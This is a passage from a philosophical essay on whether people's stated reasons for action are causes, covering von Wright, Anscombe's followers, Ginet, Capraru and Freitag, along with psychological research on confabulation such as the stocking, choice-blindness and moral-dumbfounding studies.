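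Von Wright later answered that the effective reasons are those "in whose light we understand the action". This understanding should agree with the agent's own account and fit his character, his opinions and the other things he does. The agent's account usually fits these, and the simplest way to find out why someone acted is to ask him. If they conflict, an outsider who knows the agent well may have grounds to contradict him. The reason does not have to be a purpose, since a driver who stops at a red light may simply be responding to a rule.

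Queloz draws a similar answer from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who influenced both Anscombe and von Wright. Wittgenstein imagined walking along a river with a student, James Taylor, who stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have been pointing at something, or he may have had an unconscious hatred of his teacher. We would accept that he was pointing if there was a church steeple in view, if he had never shown any ill will, and if he was known to be truthful. What Taylor says about his reason has special weight, but it is not the only evidence. Queloz also counts as evidence what a person said and did before and afterwards, and which considerations had mattered to her in similar situations.

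Evidence of this sort can count against Adrian, for example if he has never given anything anonymously, or if he lost interest in Betty's troubles once their friends had heard about the gift. An editor could similarly check how the referee treated equally flawed papers by people he liked, and an experimenter can compare a language model's explanation with its answers to related questions. If the referee regularly let such flaws pass, his explanation would not be credible, even if his statistical criticism was correct.

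Suppose Adrian's friends eventually convince him that he wanted to look generous. According to von Wright, Adrian has created a new connection between the gift and his motives by arranging facts he already knew into a different picture. Most of us would say instead that he had discovered his real reason. For von Wright, the new picture is "more true" only in the sense that it matches more of the facts about Adrian's life and character, since there is no hidden link, in his brain or elsewhere, for it to match.

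Kietzmann gives three considerations in support of von Wright. An action, such as giving money, may not be the same thing as the movement of a hand. Asking for the reason for the action differs from asking for the neural causes of the movement. And a scientist looking for the neural causes of a gift must already have identified the movement as a gift. But this last point concerns only the order in which we learn things. A doctor has to identify a rash before looking for its cause, even though the rash already has one.

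William Child makes a related objection, which Queloz discusses. A birdwatcher can tell a garden warbler from a blackcap by the song's pitch and how sustained it is, without thinking about causes. Yet the difference she detects is in which bird produced the song. Similarly, fit with a person's character might be our evidence for a causal link. Queloz replies that Child shows only that this *might* be so, while a causalist has to show that it must. That is a fair point about proof, but both sides can still use fit as evidence, and a causalist can accept everything von Wright says about how to find out someone's reason.

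The claim about creation is harder to accept. If Adrian gave the money to look generous, that seems to have been true on the day he gave it, whether or not anyone ever persuaded him of it. Von Wright can say that the facts supporting the new picture already existed. But those facts might support two pictures equally well, or a persuasive friend might get Adrian to accept the worse one. Queloz accepts that someone could behave so erratically that there was no fact about the reason for an action, and he observes that Davidson's own theory of interpretation has the same consequence.

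Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* raises two further difficulties for recent philosophers who hold that the reason for an action is whichever one makes the most sense of it. The first is that this view would make people far too rational. Someone who puts off an important task does it for a poor reason, despite having better ones. Von Wright has a partial defence, since a weak reason may fit a weak character very well. The second difficulty affects him more. Two judges with different information, or a different general understanding of the world, could settle on different motives, each choosing the one that made most sense to them. If there were no further fact for either to be right about, convicting a defendant on one judge's interpretation would be unjust.

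### Intentions and purposes without causes

Other non-causal philosophers locate the reason in the action itself, so that it doesn't depend on an interpreter. Capraru explains their proposals with the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to go to Chicago, because Carol and Steve both live there and she would like to see either of them. She goes only to see Carol.

Carl Ginet locates the difference in an intention that accompanies the action. Amelie intends, by travelling, to meet Carol, but has no such intention about Steve. The intention need not have caused her to travel. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to purpose instead. Amelie's trip is directed at meeting Carol, so Steve is a reason she had but did not act on. They take this directedness to be a basic kind of fact that we cannot analyse in terms of causes.

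These philosophers reject causes to different degrees. Ginet makes his claim only about free actions. Wilson allows that reasons may cause actions but denies that this is what we mean when we explain actions by reasons. Sehon denies that reasons are causes at all.

Their answers are simple, and Capraru thinks Ginet's meets Davidson's challenge without assuming anything a scientifically minded philosopher would have to reject. But Ginet's answer has a surprising consequence for idle reasons. Suppose the referee decided on rejection when he saw his rival's name, and then found a real flaw. By the time he sends his report, he may sincerely intend to keep a flawed paper out of the journal. If an accompanying intention is enough, he sends the rejection for that reason, even though the flaw played no part in causing it. On the causal view, the same explanation is false. It would mislead an editor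 who wanted to know whether the flaw had affected the verdict.

Fritts proposes to close this gap by asking what the agent would have done without the reason. In Fritts's example, seeing Carol, and not Steve, is the reason for Amelie's trip because Amelie would not be travelling if she were not meeting Carol. Capraru answers with a shopper who goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados. He is also running out of yogurt, but he never thinks of it. The avocados are his reason for going, even though he would have checked his list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway if the shop had cancelled the discount.

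### Why people so often do what they have reason to do

Capraru grants that philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have answered Davidson, but he poses a new challenge to them. People usually do what they have reason to do, and knowing what somebody wants and believes helps us predict what she will do. Often, she would also have done something else if she had had strong enough reasons to. We should expect all this if reasons cause actions, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence.

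Wilson addressed part of this question by taking it to be a fundamental fact about agents that they will not even try to do something unless they have some objective in view. Capraru replies that this does not explain why people would have responded to different reasons if they had had them. Human rationality also does not seem to be a fundamental fact, because it comes and goes for ordinary causes. For example, a man who has slept badly eats a whole meringue pie that he meant to share with his dinner guests, but eats sensibly the next day after a good night's sleep.

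A philosopher who denies that reasons are causes could suggest that something else causes both our reasons and our actions, as one programme might make two clocks strike together. Capraru accepts that cognitive science might find such a common cause, but it has not done so yet. Or the philosopher could say that intentions cause actions, and that people form their intentions "in the light of" their reasons. This metaphor needs explaining. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons also cause actions indirectly.

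Capraru also argues against those who, like Wilson, allow that reasons cause actions but think that something else makes them the reasons acted on. Capraru's second argument is that they have to explain why this other relation always occurs with causation, and that it would be simpler to suppose that the relation *is* causation.

The first argument is strong against anyone who denies that reasons have any influence on what people do. Capraru claims only that it shifts the burden of proof, and Anscombe's followers have a natural way to take up that burden. Kietzmann mentions several philosophers, among them David Velleman and Setiya, who think that practical knowledge helps to bring about the action as well as giving it its form. Anscombe's followers can use this view to explain why actions match reasons, provided they give up the claim that efficient causes have no role. The second argument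 is weaker. If acting for a reason requires causation and something more, such as the agent's understanding of what she is doing, then it will always involve causation without being the same thing. The climber example already gave some reason to think that something more is needed.

We can learn little about a particular act from either argument. Even if referees usually reject flawed papers because of the flaws, this one may have rejected his rival's paper out of dislike. The general match between reasons and actions is good evidence that reasons have effects, but it cannot show that the reason someone cites on a given occasion affected what they did.

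### Causal explanations by things that are not causes

Queloz tries to reconcile the two sides by separating the reason from the explanation that mentions it. Like Alvarez, he holds that a reason is what a person believes or wants, not a state of mind. Taylor's reason, that there is a fine steeple across the river, is not an event in his head, so it is not the sort of thing that could move his arm. But we cite reasons to explain why something happened, and Queloz finds it hard to see how such an explanation could leave out causes entirely.

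His solution depends on a wide sense of "causal explanation". In the narrow sense, a causal explanation must point more or less directly to the event that was the cause, as in "the ice melted because the temperature rose". In the wide sense, it may mention a feature of the situation associated with the cause, as in "the glass broke because it was fragile". A blow caused the break, and the fragility helps explain why the blow had that effect. Likewise, Taylor's belief that the steeple would please Wittgenstein explains why noticing it led Taylor to stretch out his arm. The noticing was the cause, the belief is a feature of Taylor, and his reason was what he believed.

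Davidson had already said something close to this when he paired a driver's standing wish to signal with the event of noticing the turn. Glock still thinks the change matters. If the onset of a belief causes the action, and the content of the belief is the reason, then Davidson's slogan that reasons are causes is false, and only his claim about explanations could still be true. Glock leaves open whether the best answer to the challenge is a wider notion of causation, fit with the agent's life, or the agent's deliberation.

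Queloz's proposal keeps the difference between operative and idle reasons. A fragile glass that melts in a furnace does not melt because it is fragile. Likewise, the referee can rightly believe that the statistics are flawed without that belief explaining his verdict. But the proposal does not by itself exclude the climber's case, because his wish to be rid of the weight does help to explain why his hands opened. To exclude it, we also have to ask Anscombe's question of whether he let go in order to be rid of the weight.

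## Do unnoticed influences show that people misstate their reasons?

Philosophers can stipulate what moved the referee or the man at the gym, who are invented, but psychologists have to find out what moves real people. One method is to find an influence that people are unlikely to notice, check that it changes their choices, and then ask them why they chose as they did. They rarely mention the influence. Many psychologists have concluded that people often don't know their own reasons and offer plausible ones instead.

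### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes the most famous of these experiments. Experimenters posing as consumer researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People favoured pairs on the right, choosing the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people favoured the right.

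The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate it. Jefferson (2018) writes in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* that people "always" rated the rightmost items highest, but some people chose other pairs. If people had chosen at random, about a quarter would have picked the rightmost of the four identical pairs. So some of the people who picked it would probably have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which ones.

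The same article reports experiments in which the influence was easier to remember. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later named a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

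In another experiment, people watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who spoke with a European accent. He was friendly in one interview and cold in the other. Most people who saw the cold version found his looks, accent and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the friendly version found them attractive. Those who disliked him seem to have reversed cause and effect. They said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged his accent.

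### Choosing one face and explaining another

The stocking results don't rule out that a shopper who praised the weave may really have been impressed by it. Experiments on *choice blindness* do rule this out for some answers, because they get people to explain choices they did not make. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes two of these experiments. In the first, from 2005, people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the one they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to replace the chosen photograph with the rejected one, then asked them why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps.

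In the second experiment, 80 people had four seconds to choose from each of 15 pairs. They each explained six of their choices, three of which the researchers had swapped, and they noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers discarded the trials with noticed swaps and a few unusable recordings, then compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones.

The researchers had expected huge differences. They used more than 30 measures to look for hesitation, hedging, nervous laughter, vague wording, simpler language and signs of lying. Only two measures showed any difference. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives when talking about faces they had really chosen. With so many measures, two differences this small could easily arise by chance, and neither appeared in the explanations from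 2005. The researchers' word counts did show more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations.

Some of the explanations cannot be true. One participant said they chose a face because "I love blondes", but the woman they had originally chosen had dark hair. Blonde hair was therefore not a reason for choosing her on any view of reasons, causal or non-causal. Giving this explanation might lead the participant to favour blondes in future, but it would still be a false explanation of this choice.

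### Judging an act wrong without an argument

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about acts that break a taboo but, as he described them, harm nobody. In the best-known story, a brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and suffer no psychological harm. Jefferson recounts that people called this wrong and gave reasons such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded those risks, they could give no other explanation but kept their judgement. Sandis quotes one who said "there's no way I could change my mind" while struggling to say why. Psychologists call this *moral dumbfounding*. Haidt concluded that an emotional reaction had produced the judgement and that people had looked for reasons afterwards. He thought the same was true of most moral reasoning.

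These interviews are weaker evidence about self-explanations than the swapped photographs are. Someone asked why incest is wrong may think they are being asked to justify their view, not to explain how they reached it, and failing to justify a judgement is different from misreporting where it came from. People may also doubt the story's claim that the brother and sister will come to no harm, in which case the risk of harm could still be what moves them. But if they would have condemned the act just as firmly while fully believing it was harmless, the risk made no difference to their judgement.

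### The case against people's stated reasons

Besides pointing to people's failure to mention an influence, Nisbett and Wilson proposed an explanation of where stated reasons come from. When someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, they suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and checked only that the people he most dislikes were not there, without examining his own enjoyment. His answer may well be right, but only because a common belief about parties happens to fit his case.

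If people work out their reasons from common beliefs, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should work them out equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application and rate the applicant. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who saw no application, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

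The readers' and the observers' answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Both groups were right about what had affected how intelligent the applicant seemed (the readers' answers correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses 0.98). The readers' answers about how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed had almost no relation to the true effects (correlations from −0.31 to 0.14), and the observers did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct self-explanation is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

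Choice blindness strengthens this argument. In a commentary on Johansson and colleagues, James Moore and Patrick Haggard write that the similarity between people's explanations of choices they made and choices they didn't make suggests that one process may produce both. If people can explain a choice they never made with no detectable difference in their words or manner, they may be doing the same thing when they explain a real choice. In its strongest form, the usual reading is therefore that people not only overlook some influences but also explain their choices without drawing on the process that produced them, so true and false explanations have the same source.

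Nisbett and Wilson admitted some weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that position might have been only one of several causes of a choice, and that people might have denied its effect to avoid looking foolish. The job application study is also limited because it compared group averages for only five facts, and averages can hide self-knowledge. A reader who was unusually forgiving about spilled coffee might have known this about herself, but the average would not have shown it.

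### Two answers to "Why did you choose it?"

Sandis argues that the usual reading confuses a person's reasons with the background causes that explain why the person had them. Hardly anyone thinks that being on the right-hand side of a table counts in favour of a pair of stockings, but its position could explain why it seemed smoother than the others. In that case, Sandis says, the shoppers were wrong about the stockings but correctly reported their reason for choosing the pair, which was that it seemed smoother.

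On this view, the researchers caused the confusion by asking people why they chose a pair without making clear whether they wanted a reason or a cause. Sandis complains that Wilson and Nisbett switch between "reasons" and "influences" as if the words meant the same. He thinks the shoppers answered the question about reasons and might have said something different if clearly asked about influences. This is a less convincing explanation of why almost everyone denied that position had an effect when the experimenters then asked about it directly. Sandis wants to know exactly what they asked, since position might affect either how the stockings seemed or which pair people chose. But if position made a pair seem smoother, the shoppers were wrong to deny that it had any effect.

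Sandis's example of a biased employer shows how a true statement of someone's reason can leave out something important. Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster and that they are otherwise equally good. But Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise because of a bias against women that he doesn't know he has. Sandis thinks it is true in one way to say that Frank hired Arno because of this bias and not because of Arno's typing, since Arno is not the better typist and the bias did affect the decision. But he thinks saying so misleadingly suggests that Frank was not moved by the thought of Arno's typing. Like Professor Moody's moods, the bias affected what Frank took to be a reason.

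The psychologist Bertram Malle similarly distinguishes an agent's reasons from the *causal history of reasons*, the factors that led the agent to have those reasons. "He thought Arno typed faster" gives Frank's reason. "He grew up among people who thought men were better at office work" would belong to its causal history. The agent must have had the reason in mind in some way, but may know nothing about its history. Discovering one kind of explanation does not refute the other.

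*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) applies a related distinction to the stockings, between a decision process and its causes. It argues that sceptics have mistaken the causes for the process and then blamed introspection for missing those causes. A shopper might be able to report how she compared the stockings without knowing what caused the result.

These distinctions show that the usual reading is too hasty. The fact that position affected the choice does not settle whether the stated reason was operative. Frank's case seems clear only because Sandis tells us that the belief about typing moved him. Suppose Frank had learned before deciding that Maureen typed faster, and had then concluded that typing hardly mattered and that Arno had a better telephone manner. We would suspect that he was always going to hire Arno and would have found some reason to give.

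### Before the choice or after the question

The dispute over the stockings therefore depends on when people came to admire the pair they chose. The experimenters had asked which pair was the best quality, so "it was the best" only repeats the verdict. A shopper's reason has to be more specific, such as a finer knit. She might have come to mention the knit in at least three ways.

| How the choice came about | Was the finer knit an operative reason? |
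|---|---|
| Seeing the rightmost pair last made its knit look finer, and she chose it for that. | Yes, although the knit was not really finer. |
| She compared the pairs in turn, saw no difference, and let the latest pair win the tie. | No. Comparing their quality helped to produce the choice, but no pair looked finer. |
| She settled on the rightmost pair without comparing them, and noticed its knit only when the interviewer asked for a reason. | No. |

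Sandis's account requires the first history. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest something close to the second. People usually looked at the stockings from left to right, and may have followed a simple rule of preferring the current pair if it was no worse than the one before. Because the pairs were identical, this rule leads to the last one. Newell and Shanks compare this with choosing the flat you saw on Thursday after seeing others earlier in the week, where nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced you.

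They conclude that the shoppers were entirely correct to say they chose on quality, but that is too generous. Under this rule, "it was no worse than the others, and I saw it last" would be an accurate explanation, but "it had a finer knit" would not, because no difference in the knit determined their choice.

The philosopher Louise Antony, in a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, asks why the shoppers did not report such a rule if they were using it. She answers that the experiment strongly encouraged them to confabulate. There was no good reason to prefer any of the pairs, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. She compares this to testing people's colour vision in dim light and concluding that they can't see colours. Introspection might still work well when people do have reasons. Antony and Sandis both defend people's ordinary knowledge of their reasons, but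 Sandis thinks the shoppers told the truth about theirs, while Antony thinks they had none to report.

The original experiment cannot settle who is right, because the researchers recorded which pair people chose and what they said afterwards, but not what they thought of each pair while they were looking. In all three histories, people would favour the right, praise the knit and deny that position mattered. Sandis claims that the data confirm that packaging and position work "precisely because they alter our beliefs". The stocking study does not confirm this, because the researchers neither measured those beliefs before the choice nor tried to change them.

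He has somewhat better evidence in a packaging test that the journalist Vance Packard described in 1957. Housewives tried three detergents for a few weeks, not knowing that only the boxes differed. They said the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes. They complained that the one in the mainly blue box left clothes looking dirty, and praised the one in a box with a balance of colours. The boxes may well have changed what the women noticed as they washed, as Sandis's account requires. But the women too gave their opinions only at the end, so we can't be sure.

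When the shopper thought of the knit matters whether or not reasons are causes. On the causal view, the thought could not have produced her choice if it first came to her afterward. On Anscombe's view, the knit was her reason only if she understood herself, when she chose, as choosing the pair for its knit. Sandis says we can test whether something was a person's real reason by asking what would have happened without it. He and his opponents therefore need the same missing evidence.

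### Where Sandis accepts confabulation

Sandis accepts that people confabulate, but he thinks we should say so only when we have good grounds for believing that the stated reason made no difference. He finds such grounds in moral dumbfounding, where people keep a judgement after giving up each reason for it. He also accepts that people confabulate when they explain what they did under hypnosis, and in the choice-blindness experiments, where they justify a preference they never had.

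He argues that in such cases people had no reason at all and assumed they must have had one, rather than mistaking one reason for another. This lets him maintain that people are not systematically wrong about the reasons they do act on. But their explanations are still false, since they did not act on the reasons they gave.

In a footnote, Sandis considers another version of Frank, who sincerely thinks Arno and Maureen are equally good and believes he is choosing between them at random, although his bias decides his choice. A shopper in the stocking study, faced with four identical pairs, may well be in a similar position. If she then says she chose one for its knit, she is confabulating by Sandis's own standard.

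Choice blindness makes the third history more credible because it shows that people can make up a reason when asked for one without realising it, though not that they usually do. People sound alike when they explain real and swapped choices, so we can't identify confabulation by listening for it, but we can't infer from this how many explanations of real choices are true. People may also have had only a slight preference between the faces in the swaps they missed, and therefore few reasons to remember.

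### People who can say how they chose

If people worked out their reasons only from common beliefs, they should never do better than well-informed observers. In 1987, the psychologist Peter White judged the early tests of this inconclusive. Newell and Shanks (2014) thought later studies had clearly shown that people predict their own responses better than observers do. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence for unconscious influences.

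The best recent evidence favours self-knowledge, at least for one common kind of choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers estimated from the choices how much each feature had mattered to each person, and compared this with what the person said afterwards. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, where people then had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

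Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, whom they paid for accuracy. The observers could use both common beliefs and the pattern of choices, but they were still less accurate than the people who had made the choices, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people know no more about their choices than an informed stranger could infer.

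The result is limited, partly because the researchers told people beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, which shoppers rarely do. The features were all on display, and the researchers did not test a hidden influence such as position. Someone could report correctly that kitchens mattered most to her without knowing that the order of the photographs had made one kitchen look better. Accuracy also varied a great deal, and some people did worse than chance. *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, another reply to Newell and Shanks, adds that someone may know what influences her decisions even if, when she decided, that knowledge was not conscious and had no effect.

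Still, the study supports Antony's suspicion that the stocking experiment was an unfair test. People seem to know much more about their choices when the options really differ and they have something to weigh. The study also fits Sandis's picture, since people can report their reasons accurately while knowing little about where those reasons came from. It does not show whether the shoppers had any reasons.

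### How to find out what moved the shoppers

A better experiment would first separate position from order. Wilson and Nisbett themselves suggested in 1978, according to Sandis, that people might prefer whatever they see last, rather than whatever is on the right. Experimenters could ask half the shoppers to look from right to left. If these shoppers favoured the leftmost pair, order would be the influence that needs explaining.

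The experimenters would also need to know what shoppers thought of each pair before choosing. They could ask shoppers to rate the knit of each pair while examining it. Rating the stockings might create opinions they would not otherwise have had, so a second group should choose without rating anything. If both groups favoured the last pair equally, the ratings would probably not have changed how people chose. Newell and Shanks describe a study that took a similar precaution. People learning to make predictions from several clues rated, at every step, how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings matched their predictions well, and a separate experiment found that giving ratings did not affect how accurately people predicted.

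Suppose that shoppers who chose the last pair had already rated its knit as finer. The third history would then be unlikely, but the opinion might still have had no effect on their choice. Someone can admire a knit and choose the pair only because it is nearest to hand. To test whether order influenced the choice through the opinion (mediation), the experimenters would have to change the opinion while keeping the order the same. They might show some shoppers convincing proof that all four pairs had the same knit, and then let them take one home. If those shoppers no longer favoured the last pair, the apparent difference in knit had probably influenced the other shoppers' choices.

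If they still favoured it, the result would be harder to interpret. They might have preferred the last pair for another reason, such as its colour, or they might have stopped comparing once they knew that the knit was the same and taken whichever pair they saw last. The experimenters could therefore also light the first pair better to make its knit look finer. If people switched to that pair, this would show that an apparent difference in knit can influence their choice, but not that it influenced the original shoppers.

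Even these results would describe groups. To find out why one shopper chose as she did, researchers would need to watch her make many similar choices, as Morris and colleagues did with homes and films, and vary what she believed about the options each time.

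## What a speaker asserts by giving a reason

Experiments like those with stockings and faces can show that a stated reason had no effect on a choice. This makes the speaker's explanation false only if she was claiming that the reason had an effect. Listeners usually take "I chose it because of the knit" as a report of what led to the choice. But people also give reasons to defend what they did, or to let others know how they intend to behave. If the speaker was doing only that, the experiment may not contradict anything she said.

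### Two uses of "because"

Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, compares Mary's saying "I go to London because John is there" with her saying, after a lecture on neurophysiology, "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired." In the second sentence, she explains her trip by offering a hypothesis about its cause, and the hypothesis may be wrong. Freitag thinks that in the first sentence she is giving her reason, and that giving a reason is different from describing one. Many philosophers think instead that the first sentence works in the same way as the second, so that Mary is asserting that John's being in London explains, justifies or motivates her trip.

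His main argument concerns how Mary would respond to new information. If she learned that those neurons had not fired, she would still intend to go to London and would look for another explanation. But if she learned that her friend Julie, who told her that John was in London, had mistaken a man called Jim for him, she would unpack, unless she had another good reason to go. If "because John is there" were a hypothesis about her trip, she would instead go on packing and wonder what else might be taking her to London. If she learned only that John had a double, she would become less keen to go as her doubts grew.

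Freitag concludes that Mary expresses an intention to go and a belief that John is there, and uses "because" to express that the intention rests on the belief. She doesn't assert that it does. She need not be thinking about her own mind at all, only about John. (Freitag also takes this to support Davidson's view that a reason is a state of mind, against Alvarez's view that Mary's reason would be the fact about John.)

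The argument suggests a test for the referee. Suppose the editor convinces him that he misread a table and that the statistics are sound. If his recommendation rests on the flaw, he should withdraw it. If he starts looking for another fault, he is like someone who means to go to London whatever she learns about John. The people Haidt interviewed about incest did something similar when they gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict. The test isn't conclusive, because a paper can have two faults that would each justify rejecting it.

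However, Freitag's expressive reading covers only the present tense. He treats "I went to London because John was there" as a report of an explanatory relation. Most self-explanations are in the past tense. The shoppers, for example, were describing a choice they had already made. A referee who writes "I recommend rejection because the statistics are flawed" in his report is still making the recommendation and can still withdraw it, so the expressive reading applies. When he tells the editor a month later, "I rejected it because the statistics were flawed", he is describing a past choice, as the shoppers were.

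Even a reason given in the present tense can mislead. In one of Freitag's cases, Mary believes that John is in London but cares only about seeing Joan. John wants Mary to come, so he gets Julie to convince her that Joan is there too. Freitag says that Mary could not sincerely give John's presence as her reason for going. That seems right for Mary, who knows whom she wants to see. The case of a referee who is wrong about which of his beliefs moved him is less clear. He is sincere in the ordinary sense, but he presents his recommendation as resting on the flaw when it does not. Even if we don't call this a false assertion, an editor who relies on it will be mistaken.

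The same case shows that a past-tense report can be true without giving the agent's reason. An observer who said "Mary went to London because John was there" would be right, since John's presence started the events that led her there. A referee so infuriated by a flaw that he clicked "reject" by mistake instead of "revise" could also truthfully say that he rejected the paper because the statistics were flawed. Freitag thinks such a sentence points to the agent's reason only with help from the context, and that a speaker has to mention the agent's belief to report the reason outright. But "because I believed the statistics were flawed" would also be true of the referee who clicked the wrong button. Even when a referee mentions his belief, the editor still needs the context to understand that he is giving his ground for rejecting the paper.

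### Living up to a reason

Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, argue that people use explanations of their own actions to shape their behaviour, as well as to identify the states of mind that led to those actions. Most discussions of confabulation assume that a self-explanation succeeds if it identifies the state of mind correctly. But people also use explanations to shape one another's behaviour. A parent who tells a child "you gave her the toy because you wanted to be kind" is partly teaching the child how to behave. Similarly, someone who says why she did something gives others reason to expect certain things of her, and she can then try to meet those expectations.

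They use this idea to explain *first-person authority*, the special standing people normally have when speaking about their own minds. Following the philosopher Victoria McGeer, they hold that people keep this authority partly by living up to what they say about themselves. Suppose a father concludes, sincerely and for good reasons, that time with his children matters more than promotion, but he keeps working late. When his wife points this out, he repeats his reasoning and reaches the same conclusion. Eventually she stops listening. She wants him to find out what keeps him at the office and do something about it.

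Strijbos and de Bruin apply this view to the stocking experiment. They imagine a shopper who chose a pair because of its position but believed she chose it for its knit. From then on, she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to her friends. Strijbos and de Bruin contrast her with patients who have Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. These patients make up reasons that conflict with their past and that they cannot live up to, and they take no precautions, such as keeping a journal. On this *commitment view*, confabulation can consist partly in failing to live up to the reason one has given. In *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?*, de Bruin and Strijbos (2019) go further and say that whether people act in line with what they say about themselves matters more than whether their account of the causes is true.

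People can create this match by changing either their behavior or their account of themselves. A referee who has cited the statistics could start checking his friends' papers just as strictly. Or he could admit that the rivalry affects him and stop reviewing his rival's work. Either change would give the editor grounds to trust him in future, but she would still not know why he rejected the paper in front of her.

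### Why people don't say "I don't know"

If people often lack a reason for a preference, it is puzzling that they rarely say so. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, suggests that they feel obliged to know their motivating reasons and to explain their attitudes by them. Suppose someone says she prefers a branded yogurt to a supermarket's own because the advertising made it look sophisticated. Even if this is true, Keeling thinks, we would expect her to talk about the flavour. It would be equally odd for someone to say that a reliable website gives Managua as the capital of Nicaragua, but that this is not his reason for believing it.

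Keeling argues that people confabulate because they want to have met this obligation. This wish makes them overrate any evidence that they had a reason and overlook evidence that they did not, such as having no memory of comparing the stockings. This would explain why people who confabulate offer reasons rather than background causes. In a 2012 choice-blindness study of moral opinions, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Two of them had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent, but then defended the opposite view by saying that nobody should have to get hurt, not by saying that their parents had taught them to think so.

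People also give such reasons when researchers have told them that nobody will read their answers. Keeling uses this as evidence against the suggestion that they are only trying to avoid embarrassment. The evidence is useful, but people who have spent their lives explaining themselves to others may keep up the habit when they are alone.

Keeling also thinks that people wrongly attribute reasons to themselves more readily than to others. That would be surprising if, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested, people explain themselves the same way they explain strangers. She admits that nobody has tested her claim directly. In the closest study she cites, people who described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent gave more reasons for their own behaviour than observers did, but those people may well have had the reasons they gave.

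Whatever the answers to these questions, someone who confabulates to meet the obligation she describes fails to meet it, because it requires a reason that is true, and not just by luck. If people do feel this obligation, they regard their explanations as more than ways to present themselves well or promises about the future.

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) accepts that confabulated explanations are ill-grounded but argues that giving them has benefits. One of her examples closely resembles the problem of the sound but idle reason. Freya chooses a nightgown because it is on the right, but she doesn't realise this and says she chose it because it is softer, which it is. Bortolotti counts the explanation as inaccurate but less harmful than praising one of four identical pairs of stockings, because it does not commit Freya to any false belief about the nightgown.

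According to Bortolotti, giving reasons helps people see themselves as competent and fairly consistent, which makes them more likely to persist with their goals. It also gives other people something to question. She cites a study of job-seeking graduates in which those who played down how much their preferences had changed felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable offers. This shows a possible benefit of feeling consistent, though not necessarily of making up reasons. In a blog post, *Authoring choices and constructing the self*, she adds that people can author a choice by giving what they take to be their best reason for it, even if that reason did not cause it. They can then connect the choice with their other attitudes and perhaps revise it.

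How much anyone gains from this depends on who is listening. *Confabulation*, a reply to critics of Bortolotti's work, discusses an objection from Elly Vintiadis about a victim of domestic violence who tells herself that all couples have fights. If she shares this account, someone may challenge it, and she may come to see that her partner is abusing her. But Vintiadis points out that nobody is likely to challenge it in a society where men commonly beat women. A referee whose editor simply files his report also learns little from giving a reason. Even where the benefits are real, they are grounds for encouraging people to explain themselves, not for believing what they say. Bortolotti herself says that the benefits do not cancel the loss of accuracy.

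### Do made-up reasons change later choices?

Several choice-blindness studies suggest that people don't immediately forget the reasons they make up, or at least that the preferences they have defended can last. If people did forget these reasons immediately, the commitment view would matter little in practice.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the experiment with swapped photographs of faces on 40 people, then had them choose from all the pairs a second time, with no swaps. People repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time if the experimenter had not swapped the faces in the first round, but only 56.6% of the time if the experimenter had. When people had not noticed the swap, this fell to 43.8%, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than their original choice.

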